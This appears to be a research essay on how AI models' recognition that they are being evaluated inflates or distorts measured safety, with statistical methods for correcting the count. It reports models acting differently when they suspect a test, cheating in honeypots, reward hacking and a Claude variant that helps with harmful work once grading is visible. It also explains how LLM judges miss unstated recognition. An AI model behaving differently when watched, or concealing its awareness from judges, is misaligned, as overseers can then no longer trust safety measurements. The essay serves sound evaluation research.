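*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), by UK AISI and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined how models' refusals relate to their saying that they might be under evaluation. The study used about 19 benchmarks, many of them collections of harmful requests, and an LLM judge flagged runs in which the model explicitly considered that it might be under evaluation. The judge flagged about 3–6% of runs, according to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a later post that builds on this work. The models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs.

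Refusing a harmful request is the desired behaviour, so these gaps suggest that d is positive. Their direct contribution to a safety score is small. Even if 6% of runs contained a statement and each of these runs was 18 points more likely to end in a refusal, the overall refusal rate would rise by only about 1.1 points. The contribution could be much larger if the judge missed most recognition. Suppose it detected one case in ten, and recognition raised refusals by 18 points whether or not the model stated it. A rise in flagged runs from 3% to 6% would then mean that true recognition rose from 30% to 60%, and the refusal rate would rise by 5.4 points with no change in behaviour in unaware runs.

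Stated recognition of tests roughly doubled between two versions of one model, Olmo 3 32B Think and Olmo 3.1 32B Think. They share the same base model and training data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Few published comparisons isolate a single training step so well. The step was mostly meant to improve capabilities, though, so this example shows how recognition can distort a before-and-after comparison but not what safety training does.

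The later post used the same judge to track stated recognition throughout Olmo's training. Its team ran 444 safety prompts eight times each at many checkpoints. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of traces mentioned an evaluation. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate substantially, and preference training cut it sharply. Reinforcement learning raised it again, by a factor of about 1.5 on average between the first and last checkpoints of that stage. On Fortress, whose prompts give more realistic context, the rate rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, but from the lowest level of the five benchmarks.

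Some of these statements probably came from imitation. The team compared the training data on 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the fine-tuning and the preference data. Another model had written the fine-tuning responses, and 21% of them contained such statements, compared with 8% of the preferred responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones in the preference data. A model can learn from such examples to write "maybe this is a test" as a stock phrase. If it often does so without recognising a test, p falls and the gap between flagged and unflagged runs shrinks. The preference stage remains puzzling, since favouring responses with more of these statements should make them more common. A reader of the post raised this objection and suggested that other properties of the responses might be responsible.

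To test whether recognition affects refusals, the team took the Fortress questions that had produced both flagged and unflagged runs and compared refusals within each question. The effect varied widely between checkpoints. It seemed to grow over reinforcement learning but showed no clear trend during supervised fine-tuning.

The variation is unsurprising in a sample this small. If each run had a 3% chance of containing a statement, only about 22 of the 100 Fortress questions would have at least one flagged run out of eight, and most of those would have exactly one. The growth during reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that training increased d. Because of the undercount, it could also reflect a change in p or in the hidden share.

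It's also unclear whether a suspicion of this kind should count as recognising a safety evaluation. Some of the flagged traces contain remarks such as "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", which could equally describe a real user trying to get round the model's safeguards. A reader of the post pointed out that the requested text would be harmful outside the conversation whatever the user's purpose. A model that refuses because someone seems to be probing it would presumably also refuse in real use, where people often probe models, so a positive d in these runs would not mean that the benchmark overstates the model's safety. Overstatement is a more serious worry in tests of sabotage or deception, where a model that believes the scenario is fake may also believe that nothing is at stake.

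### When models do worse in the test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents on long tasks respond when they come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. They compared six models' success rates in a safety test with their success rates in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, whereas evaluators usually fear that models will do better in tests than in real use.

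Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a test called "Respect warnings" and real cases taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

If recognition were the only difference between the two settings, d would have to be negative. In a hypothetical model that recognised 70% of tests, wrongly suspected a test in 15% of real cases and scored 20 points lower in tests than in real cases, d would be about −36 points. But when the researchers told the agent that it was being evaluated, its behaviour did not change significantly. On its face, this suggests that recognition by itself has little effect.

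The intervention is weaker evidence than it looks, because models already recognised the test in so many runs. If they did so as often as the flagged rates suggest, the announcement could add recognition in at most 16% to 43% of runs. With a d of −30 points, success would fall by only about 5 to 13 points, and by less if some of the remaining runs contained unstated recognition. A small experiment could easily miss a change of that size. Adding the announcement to tasks that models usually take to be real would be a stronger check.

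The gap between test and real use may also have other causes. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model can mistake a test for real use and still behave differently once deployed, because the test does not resemble the deployment closely enough. Its example is a model that builds a company's security infrastructure in a realistic test and is later used for cybersecurity in a different setting. In the OpenAI study, the warnings in the test may have been harder to interpret than those in real programming work. Infobae reports that the researchers say they matched test cases to real ones approximately and that a sample of six models limits their conclusions.

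If a deployed model wrongly believes it is being tested in up to a quarter of cases, its behaviour in real use also mixes aware and unaware responses, and the unaware rate r^U_T alone does not describe it. The error from using r^U_T alone is small if d is close to zero. With the hypothetical d of −36 points and mistaken suspicion in 15% of real cases, the misbehaviour rate in use would be about 5 points higher than the unaware rate.

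Despite the gap, the test was useful for ranking models. In a later post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI says that models with better scores in the test also tended to do better in real use. A comparison can therefore rank two models correctly even when both scores are wrong. This is less reassuring for a single round of safety training, because the two versions may differ less than the six models did.

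### What the model thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to the models often misunderstanding what the test was about. Infobae reports that the models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, hoping the agent will obey them. A well-behaved agent ignores such instructions, but a warning in a file can look much the same. If the agent thinks the warning is a planted trick, it may carry on and believe it has passed, while the test records a failure. If it thinks the evaluator wants it to heed the warning, it may stop instead. In both cases, the agent is trying to do what it thinks the evaluator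 wants.

The 38.5-point difference between the two groups does not estimate d, because d compares behaviour with and without recognition, and both groups contain recognition. The difference is also a correlation within runs, so some of it could come from the tasks themselves. Clearer warnings may be easier to obey and also make the test's purpose easier to guess.

The intervention supports a causal reading, because success rose substantially when the prompt named the correct objective and fell substantially when it named the incorrect one. The gap between test and real use was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. However, naming the correct objective also shows the agent what a good answer looks like, so the prompt works partly as an instruction. A model that works out the correct objective unaided, and is less sure of it, may respond less strongly.

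Qwen3-32B's refusals similarly depended on the supposed purpose of the test. Zhuang and Aranguri found that, however they steered the model, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in supposed tests of ability than in supposed tests of safety. They also took runs in which the model had not said it was being tested, and started its reasoning with a sentence suggesting one kind of test or the other. Ten of the eleven sentences moved compliance in the predicted direction. If each sentence had been equally likely to raise or lower compliance, at least ten would have matched the prediction by chance about 0.6% of the time, although similarly worded sentences are not really independent trials.

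Their result complicates attempts to suppress recognition, because a developer could remove most statements about ability tests and hardly change those about safety tests. The total count would fall sharply while behaviour stayed about the same. This is one possible explanation for why, in Petri 2.0, measured awareness fell by nearly half but misbehaviour rates barely changed.

A single yes-or-no variable for test recognition can also hide a change caused by training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both before and after training a model recognises the test in 60% of runs and misbehaves in 30% of the runs where it doesn't. When it recognises the test, it misbehaves in 10% of runs if it guesses the test's purpose correctly and 50% if it guesses wrongly. Before training, half of its guesses are right, so the two effects cancel and d is zero. After training, nine in ten are right, and d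 is 16 points. The headline rate falls from 30% to 20.4%.

None of that gain comes from better behaviour in unaware runs, and the recognition and flagged rates are unchanged. Even after filtering, a false gain remains. If the judge catches half of all recognition in both models, the filtered rate falls from 30% to about 23.1%. This false gain of 6.9 points arises because the hidden recognition now has a different effect on behaviour, even though recognition, sensitivity and the hidden share are the same in both models.

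Anti-scheming training could plausibly have this effect, because a model that has learned rules against deception may more easily guess that a test is about honesty. Apollo Research noted that the models in its study often guessed the evaluation's purpose and the desired behaviour incorrectly, so training could have made their guesses more accurate. Nobody has shown that it did. An evaluator could check by having the judge record the model's stated objective, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and comparing how often each objective appears before and after training.

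A yes-or-no variable leaves out more than the kind of recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring awareness in open models and finds little correlation between their results. The measures fall into three loosely connected groups: whether the model can tell tests from real use, whether its activations represent the difference, and whether its behaviour changes when a prompt is framed as a safety matter. A model that is good at spotting tests therefore may not change its behaviour in them. Evaluators have to measure d separately because they cannot infer it from a high recognition rate.

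### Whether training changes the effect

A correction that uses one value of d for both models assumes that training does not change the effect of recognition. A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that d can change considerably even between successive releases. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment that tempts a model to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

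The falls of 27 and 4 points equal d only if neither model ever recognised the test without the line and both always did with it. If the models already recognised some tests, d must be larger. The table shows what the results would imply under three assumptions: the line made both models recognise every test, a model behaved the same whether it recognised the test unaided or from the line, and both models recognised tests equally often without the line. The rates in the first column are invented.

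| Recognition without the line | d, Fable 5.1 | d, Fable 5.2 | Unaware rate, Fable 5.1 | Unaware rate, Fable 5.2 | Unaware gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 27 | 57% | 34% | 23 |
| 20% | 5 | 34 | 58% | 41% | 17 |
| 50% | 8 | 54 | 61% | 61% | 0 |

Fable 5.2 cheated 23 points less often than Fable 5.1 without the line and 46 points less often with it. If both models had recognised the honeypot half the time without being told, the whole 23-point improvement would come from recognition. If neither had recognised it, the improvement would be real, at least for this environment. The experiment can't show which case is true, because it didn't measure how often the models recognised the test without the line.

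There are other reasons for caution. The work took a couple of days and tested one added line in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two models also differ in ways other than a round of safety training. A line about measuring behaviour might remind a model to be careful even if it already knew it was in a test.

Other observations in the post are consistent with a large d for Fable 5.2 but don't establish it. On the group's honeypot benchmark, the model cheated in only about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 did cheat when peralice gave it a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. It also seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. A model that behaves well mainly when a honeypot is easy to spot would produce this pattern,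 although a single ordinary task is limited evidence for the comparison.

In its published constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company aims for, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property evaluation invariance. In our notation, it means that d is zero. Even if training achieved this, recognition could still distort the untrained model's rate.

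In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

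This share combines how often a model recognises a test with how often that recognition affects its behaviour, so a rise could come from either. It also omits the direction of the effect. A transcript in which the model refused to cheat because it recognised the test counts the same as one in which it took a risk because it thought nothing was real. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour, which leaves readers no way to adjust their confidence in the results.

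Training can even make a model behave worse when it recognises a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026), who deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated freely on benchmarks. On alignment tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it was no worse than the regular model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it would do such things if the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

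Believing that a task will be graded is different from believing that one's safety is being tested. Hacker Opus was designed to be an extreme case, but ordinary capability training may still leave a weaker form of the same habit. If later safety training removed it, the measured improvement would be too large. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises grading in half of its test runs and that this raises its misbehaviour rate in those runs by 30 points. Training that removed only this effect would cut the overall rate by 15 points, even though the model's behaviour would be unchanged when it did not recognise grading.

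## Correcting the count with estimated error rates

An evaluator who knows how often the count misses recognition and how often it flags runs without any can use simple algebra to calculate the true rate from the flagged rate. Epidemiologists have had a formula for this since 1978. A before-and-after comparison requires separate error rates for each model, and the corrected rates become very uncertain when the count misses most recognition.

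### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out the adjustment that now bears their names. In the notation used here, it comes from solving v = s·a + f·(1 − a) for the true recognition rate:

a_T = (v_T − f_T) / (s_T − f_T)

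If the model never recognised a test, the flagged rate would be f_T, and if it always did, the rate would be s_T. The formula calculates how far the observed rate is from f_T, as a fraction of the distance from f_T to s_T. In invented example A, sensitivity falls from 50% to 10% and there are no false positives, so flagged rates of 10% before training and 6% after correspond to true rates of 20% and 60%.

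The correction can also lower a rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate study of the rapid test found a sensitivity of about 94% and a false-positive rate of about 3%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because the separate study included only 32 women without HIV.

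When the assumed false-positive rate exceeds the flagged rate, the corrected rate is negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity (1 − f) was based on three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

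The formula also fails when the count is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the faults in an AI agent's conversations. In one batch, the judge flagged none, although human reviewers confirmed 23. Dividing zero by a sensitivity of 0.2 still gives zero. Similarly, if safety training stopped a model from mentioning tests altogether, the formula couldn't recover how often the model recognized them.

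### Why one error rate for both models fails

The judge's error rates can differ between the two models even when the judge and its instructions are the same, so they should be estimated separately for each model. In example A, an evaluator who checked equal numbers of runs with recognition from the two models and pooled the results would find an average sensitivity of 30%. Dividing the flagged rates of 10% and 6% by 0.3 gives 33% and 20%, so recognition would appear to have fallen by 13 points when it actually rose by 40.

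A shared correction can't get the direction right here, because with the same s and f for both models the formula reduces to

a_1 − a_0 = (v_1 − v_0) / (s − f)

As long as s is larger than f, the correction enlarges the change in the flagged rate and never reverses it. The corrected estimate can therefore be worse than the uncorrected one. With a known recognition effect of 15 points, the rates corrected with s = 0.3 give an estimated unaware gain of 8 points, which is further from the true value of zero than the 6.6 points estimated from the uncorrected rates.

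Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case of this failure. A judge read two models' reasoning on biology questions and decided whether it led to the right answer. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions and only 74.6% of Gemma's. The judge's raw verdicts therefore put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates widened the interval enough to include the true difference, but it then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

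Finding no significant difference between two models' error rates is not enough to justify using the same rates for both. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's overall quality (s − f) did not differ significantly between them. Correcting both with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

A good overall score for the judge doesn't justify it either. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer for finding unsupported claims in models' replies to six kinds of prompt. Its overall F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another. Chance could explain much of that range, since there were only 48 replies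 per kind of prompt, but the range wasn't visible in the overall score.

### How uncertainty grows at low sensitivity

The correction divides by s − f, so it magnifies any error in the flagged rate. With a sensitivity of 5% and no false positives, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate. A flagged rate of 3% would imply a true recognition rate of 60%. If the judge's false-positive rate were actually 2%, the true recognition rate would be 33%.

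The error rates are themselves estimates, and Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the common practice of treating them as known. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance includes a term for each source of error:

Var(a) ≈ [v(1 − v)/n + a²·s(1 − s)/m + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/r] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of test runs, m is the number of runs with recognition used to estimate s, and r is the number of runs without recognition used to estimate f. Suppose the evaluator in example A has 1,000 test runs per model, has estimated each sensitivity from 100 runs with recognition, and knows there are no false positives. The corrected rate is then 20% before training, plus or minus about 5 points, and 60% after training, plus or minus about 38. The rise of 40 points has a 95% interval from about 1 to 79. Ten times as many test runs would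 narrow the margin after training only to about 36 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of s.

This formula relies on a normal approximation, and intervals based on that approximation perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. An alternative is a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 10,000 repetitions for a classifier that compared reviews of scientific papers, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the sensitivity and specificity, then applying the correction. For a safety comparison, each repetition should resample the prompts, keep both models' runs on a prompt together, redraw the error rates separately for each model and recompute the gain.

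No interval method can make up for too few validated runs. At a sensitivity of 5%, an evaluator who checks 20 runs in which the model recognized the evaluation has a 36% chance of finding no flags among them. The estimated sensitivity would then be zero, and the correction would be undefined.

### Correcting the table of recognition and behaviour

A corrected recognition rate still doesn't reveal how the model behaves in unaware runs. For that, the evaluator has to correct the joint table of recognition and misbehaviour. For one model, let A = 1 mean that the run contained recognition, and let Y be 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for good behaviour. Among runs with behaviour y, the judge flags a share s_y of those with recognition and f_y of those without. Applying the same algebra within each kind of behaviour gives

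P(A=1, Y=y) = [P(flag, Y=y) − f_y·P(Y=y)] / (s_y − f_y)

Subtracting the corrected counts of aware runs from the totals gives the number of unaware runs. The table shows this calculation for the trained model in example A, with 1,000 runs and a sensitivity of 10% for both kinds of behaviour.

| | Misbehaved | Behaved well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |
| Flagged runs | 3 | 57 | 60 |
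| Runs with recognition, corrected | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Runs without recognition, corrected | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The unaware rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%, which is correct. The same calculation for the untrained model also gives 20%, so the false gain of 6 points disappears.

However, this result depends on three flagged runs. Suppose the trained model mentions tests only when it goes on to behave well, so all 60 flagged runs are well-behaved. An evaluator who still assumed 10% sensitivity for both kinds of behaviour would conclude that none of the 110 misbehaving runs contained recognition. The estimated unaware rate would be 27.5%, and training would seem to have done harm. Even if sensitivity were 10% for both, there would be about a 4% chance that none of the 30 misbehaving runs with recognition were flagged.

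Some wrong error rates can be detected because they produce impossible counts. If 12 of the flagged runs had misbehaved, the corrected count of misbehaving runs with recognition would be 120, but only 110 runs misbehaved in all. Edwards and colleagues recommend excluding error rates that are incompatible with the data in this way.

Estimating s_y and f_y separately requires enough validated runs of each kind. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* sets out the calculation for studies in which the error depends on the outcome. VanderWeele and Li point out that such rates are hard to obtain without a validation study. They may be hard to obtain even with one if the model misbehaves as rarely as the trained o3. An evaluator would need about 25,000 runs to collect 100 misbehaving ones, and only those in which the model recognized the evaluation would help to estimate sensitivity.

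Recognition is a mediator, a variable that a treatment changes and that then affects the outcome. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that measurement error in mediators has received much less attention than confounding. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* summarises one exception, a study by Jackson and colleagues of deaths among patients on different antipsychotic drugs. Jackson's team worried that their data missed some medical events, so they varied the assumed sensitivity from 25% to 75%, separately for patients who died and patients who survived. Some events explained a larger share of the difference in deaths as the assumed sensitivity fell. The assumption about survivors seemed to matter more than the one about patients who died.

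*Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (Jiang and Ding, 2019) extends the correction to errors that differ between treated and untreated groups, using separate error rates for each group. But Jiang and Ding assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the mismeasured variable. That would rule out the intended effect of safety training, which is a change in behaviour that doesn't depend on recognising the test.

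### What a validation sample needs

Validation runs should come from the model, tests and settings that the evaluator will report on. Edwards and colleagues call error rates transportable when they hold in both the validation data and the main study, and suggest that the lack of suitable rates may be the largest barrier to using the correction. The judge caught recognition in about 13% of the section-sign organism's runs with the sign. Dividing o3's rates of stated recognition by 0.13 would raise them from 2.3% and 4.5% to about 18% and 35%, but these figures would mean very little because o3 is a different model and was given different tests, and stated recognition was defined differently.

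Because training can change sensitivity, an evaluator also needs a new sample for each checkpoint, and another if the judge or its instructions change.

The sample must include unflagged runs, because checking only flagged runs shows how many flags are right but not how many cases the judge missed. Evaluators also need to know how likely each run was to be sampled so they can weight it correctly. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's flags for neutral prompts were right in a sample enriched with difficult cases, compared with 96% in a representative sample.

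The judge's sensitivity and the flagged rate must also be measured in the same unit. *Catching One in Five* measured sensitivity by the kinds of fault its judge caught, but its flagged rate counted turns in a conversation, so the corrected figures were accurate only to an order of magnitude. Likewise, a sensitivity measured as the share of prompts on which the judge catches recognition at least once can't correct a flagged rate measured as a share of runs.

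Evaluators could tell a model that it is in a test, so that they know it is aware of the test, and then measure how often it says so. But a model may have less reason to write "this may be a test" when the prompt has already told it. How often it mentions the test may also depend on its incentives, as in o3's quiz.

If the evaluator has an accurate reference standard for a random sample of test runs, the count may not be worth correcting. Suppose the evaluator applies the standard to 200 random runs of the trained model in example A, and 120 contain recognition. That share gives an estimate of 60%, with a margin of about 7 points. Using the same 120 runs to estimate sensitivity and then correcting the count from 1,000 test runs gives the same estimate, but with a margin of about 35 points. Fiedler compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with a method called PPI++, which starts from the share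 in the labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only as far as they add precision. When the judge is poor, PPI++ relies on the labelled sample. It was the most reliable method in Fiedler's comparisons, although on the biology questions it estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

The correction is more useful when the evaluator deliberately makes the validation sample unrepresentative, for example by seeking out runs with recognition. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the labels adaptively between positive and negative cases to shorten the interval. For the trained model in example A, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the best split under the variance formula is between four and five runs with recognition for every run without it.

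### When the reference standard misses the same runs

Fiedler's study used an answer key to check whether solutions were right. There is no comparable way to check whether a model recognized an evaluation without saying so, and probes and questions asked afterwards have large errors of their own.

A reference standard that misses some cases can still be used to estimate the count's sensitivity if its misses are unrelated to the count's. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects only half of all infections and has no false positives. Comparing a second test against it gives that test's true sensitivity of 80% if the two tests err independently, but 96% if their errors are moderately correlated among infected people.

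Measurements of evaluation awareness are likely to have correlated errors. If an evaluator shows a model a transcript in which the model wrote "this looks like a test" and asks whether it was a test, the model can rely on its own remark. Asking afterwards may therefore detect nearly all the recognition the model stated but miss much of what it left unstated. A probe may have the same weakness if recognition is easiest to detect in the activations when the model is about to mention it.

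Suppose that in example A the reference standard detects half of all recognition in each model, including every case the judge flags. Before training, it finds 100 cases in 1,000 runs and the judge flags all of them, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 100%. After training, it finds 300 cases and the judge flags 60, so sensitivity appears to be 20%. Correcting the judge's counts with these sensitivities gives recognition rates of 10% and 30%, the same rates the reference standard found. With a recognition effect of 15 points, the evaluator would attribute 3 points of the raw 6-point gain to recognition and wrongly conclude that the other 3 were real.

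Estimating false positives from the same reference standard causes a similar problem even if the errors are independent. Some of the runs that the standard classifies as unaware contain recognition it missed, so some of the judge's correct flags are counted as mistakes. If the evaluator estimates both error rates this way on a representative sample, the corrected rate always equals the reference standard's own rate. It's safer to check for false positives by reading the flagged passages, since many of the judge's mistakes are misreadings of the text.

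Training may also change how strongly the errors are correlated. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two tests against an imperfect reference and found strong bias in the difference only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The same bias could arise here if the reference standard depended on the model's readiness to talk about tests in one checkpoint but not in the other. Standard corrections for an imperfect reference offer little help, because all those examined in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when errors were correlated.

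### What perfect measurement would leave

Even if recognition were measured perfectly, dropping the recognised runs would leave different sets of scenarios before and after training, which is the selection problem that Montgomery and colleagues describe. Adjusting statistically for recognition doesn't avoid this problem either.

Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed comparing treatments within groups defined by the values the intermediate variable would take under each treatment. Each group contains the same cases under both treatments, so a difference in outcomes within it is an effect of the treatment. For simplicity, suppose that each model either always or never recognises a given scenario. The scenarios then fall into four groups.

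| Recognised by | What the comparison within the group measures |
|---|---|
| Neither model | The change in unaware behaviour |
| Both models | The change in behaviour when the model recognises the test |
| Only the trained model | The effects of training and of new recognition combined |
| Only the untrained model | The effects of training and of lost recognition combined |

The unaware rates before and after training both cover the scenarios that neither model recognises. The rate before training also covers those that only the trained model recognises, while the rate after training also covers those that only the untrained model recognises. In the earlier example of crude and subtle traps, where training seemed to do harm, the scenarios that neither model recognises are the subtle traps. The misbehaviour rate on these is 30% both before and after training, which correctly shows no change.

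The selection can also produce a false gain. If the trained model had instead learned to recognise the traps on which it misbehaved 30% of the time, the unaware runs would include only traps on which it misbehaved 10% of the time. The misbehaviour rate in unaware runs would fall from 20% to 10%, even though it had not changed on any individual trap.

Evaluators have an advantage over medical researchers here because they can give the same scenario to both models. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* compares outcomes among patients who would survive whether or not they received a feeding tube, but each patient either receives the tube or doesn't, so nobody can observe who belongs to that group.

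A model may, however, recognise a scenario in some runs and miss it in others. The evaluator can then compare unaware runs prompt by prompt, but the unaware runs of a prompt may still differ systematically from its other runs. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the condition for a valid comparison: the intermediate variable, here awareness, must be as good as random once the treatment and the other measured characteristics are taken into account. This might hold if awareness varies between runs of one prompt by chance, but not if the same early wariness makes the model both suspect a test and behave well.

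If the "neither" group is chosen from noisy counts, it will still contain some hidden recognition. A prompt that the judge would flag in 20% of runs has a 17% chance of not being flagged in any of eight. *Progressing, not regressing* warns that in research on unconscious processing, participants wrongly classified as unaware may account for any effect found in the "unaware" group. For such studies, Shanks recommends selecting participants with one measurement of awareness and checking them with a second, independent one. The two could come from the odd and even trials of a single test. An evaluator could similarly choose prompts using half of the runs, then use the other half to measure behaviour and check how much recognition remains. This corrects for chance in the selection, but not for recognition that the judge can never detect.

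The "neither" group may also be small. In example A, if the trained model still recognises everything that the untrained one did, the group makes up 40% of scenarios, and it would be smaller still for a model that recognises most tests. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises the same concern about medical studies, where a small or empty group makes it unclear how useful the effect is for a decision. If the scenarios left in the group are the most realistic ones, they are a fair guide to real use. But they may instead be mild scenarios that gave neither model reason for suspicion, and a gain there would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when the temptation is strong.

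## Bounds and tipping points for the behavioural gain

Without a trustworthy reference standard, an evaluator can't calculate how often a model recognised its tests, but can still use the data to rule out some possibilities. For example, if the model recognised the test in at most a third of the unflagged runs, its average behaviour in the remaining runs can differ by only a limited amount from the average across all unflagged runs. The evaluator can also calculate how much unstated recognition would wipe out the measured gain.

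### Limits on the unaware rate

Errors in data can make a quantity impossible to estimate. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* that an analyst can often still bound it. To do so, the analyst needs an upper limit on the share of bad observations.

In a filtered comparison, the bad observations are the unflagged runs in which the model recognised the test. Take the trained model in invented example A. After filtering, 940 runs remain, of which 107 misbehaved and 540 contain recognition, but the evaluator can't tell how far these two groups overlap. If they don't overlap at all, the 400 unaware runs contain all 107 cases of misbehaviour, and the unaware rate is 26.8%. If every misbehaving run contained recognition, the unaware rate is zero. In general,

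(q_T − w_T) / (1 − w_T) ≤ r^U_T ≤ q_T / (1 − w_T)

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. This assumes that the filter removed few unaware runs, or removed them regardless of behaviour. The interval widens as w_T grows, so an evaluator who knows only a maximum for w_T can use that maximum. For the untrained model in example A, the limits are 8.1% and 20.6%. The unaware gain could then be anything from −18.6 to +20.6 points. More runs wouldn't narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing which runs contain recognition.

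An earlier version of the work, Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), uses American household incomes as an example. Official figures for 1989 put 51.5% of households below $30,000, but the Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. Among households that answered in full, the share therefore lay between 44.8% and 58.6%. Among all households, it lay between 39.4% and 63.6%, because nobody knew what the remaining households would have reported.

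Evaluators have a similar choice of what to estimate. The unaware rate covers only the runs in which the model did not recognise the test, just as the narrower interval covers only the households that answered. A developer may instead want to know how the model would have behaved across all the runs if it had recognised none of the tests. That rate lies between q_T − w_T and q_T + w_T, or between 0 and 69% for the trained model in example A. The two rates are the same if recognition occurs at random, but they can differ widely if the model mainly recognises the tests in which it would otherwise be most likely to misbehave.

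### If recognition never goes with more misbehaviour

The limits become much tighter if the aware rate is never higher than the unaware rate. This is a monotonicity assumption, meaning that the difference can go in only one direction. The filtered rate q_T is then an average of the unaware rate and something no larger, so the unaware rate can't be below q_T. Combining the worst case for each model, and then the best case, gives

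q_0 − q_1/(1 − w_1) ≤ r^U_0 − r^U_1 ≤ q_0/(1 − w_0) − q_1

| Example A (invented) | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered rate | 18.3% | 11.4% | 7.0 |
| Unaware rate, no assumption about direction | 8.1% to 20.6% | 0% to 26.8% | −18.6 to 20.6 |
| Unaware rate, with monotonicity | 18.3% to 20.6% | 11.4% to 26.8% | −8.4 to 9.2 |

The true gain in example A is zero, and the last interval includes it. But the evaluator needed to know both hidden shares to calculate that interval. A tipping point requires less. The lower limit on the gain reaches zero when

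w_1 = 1 − q_1/q_0

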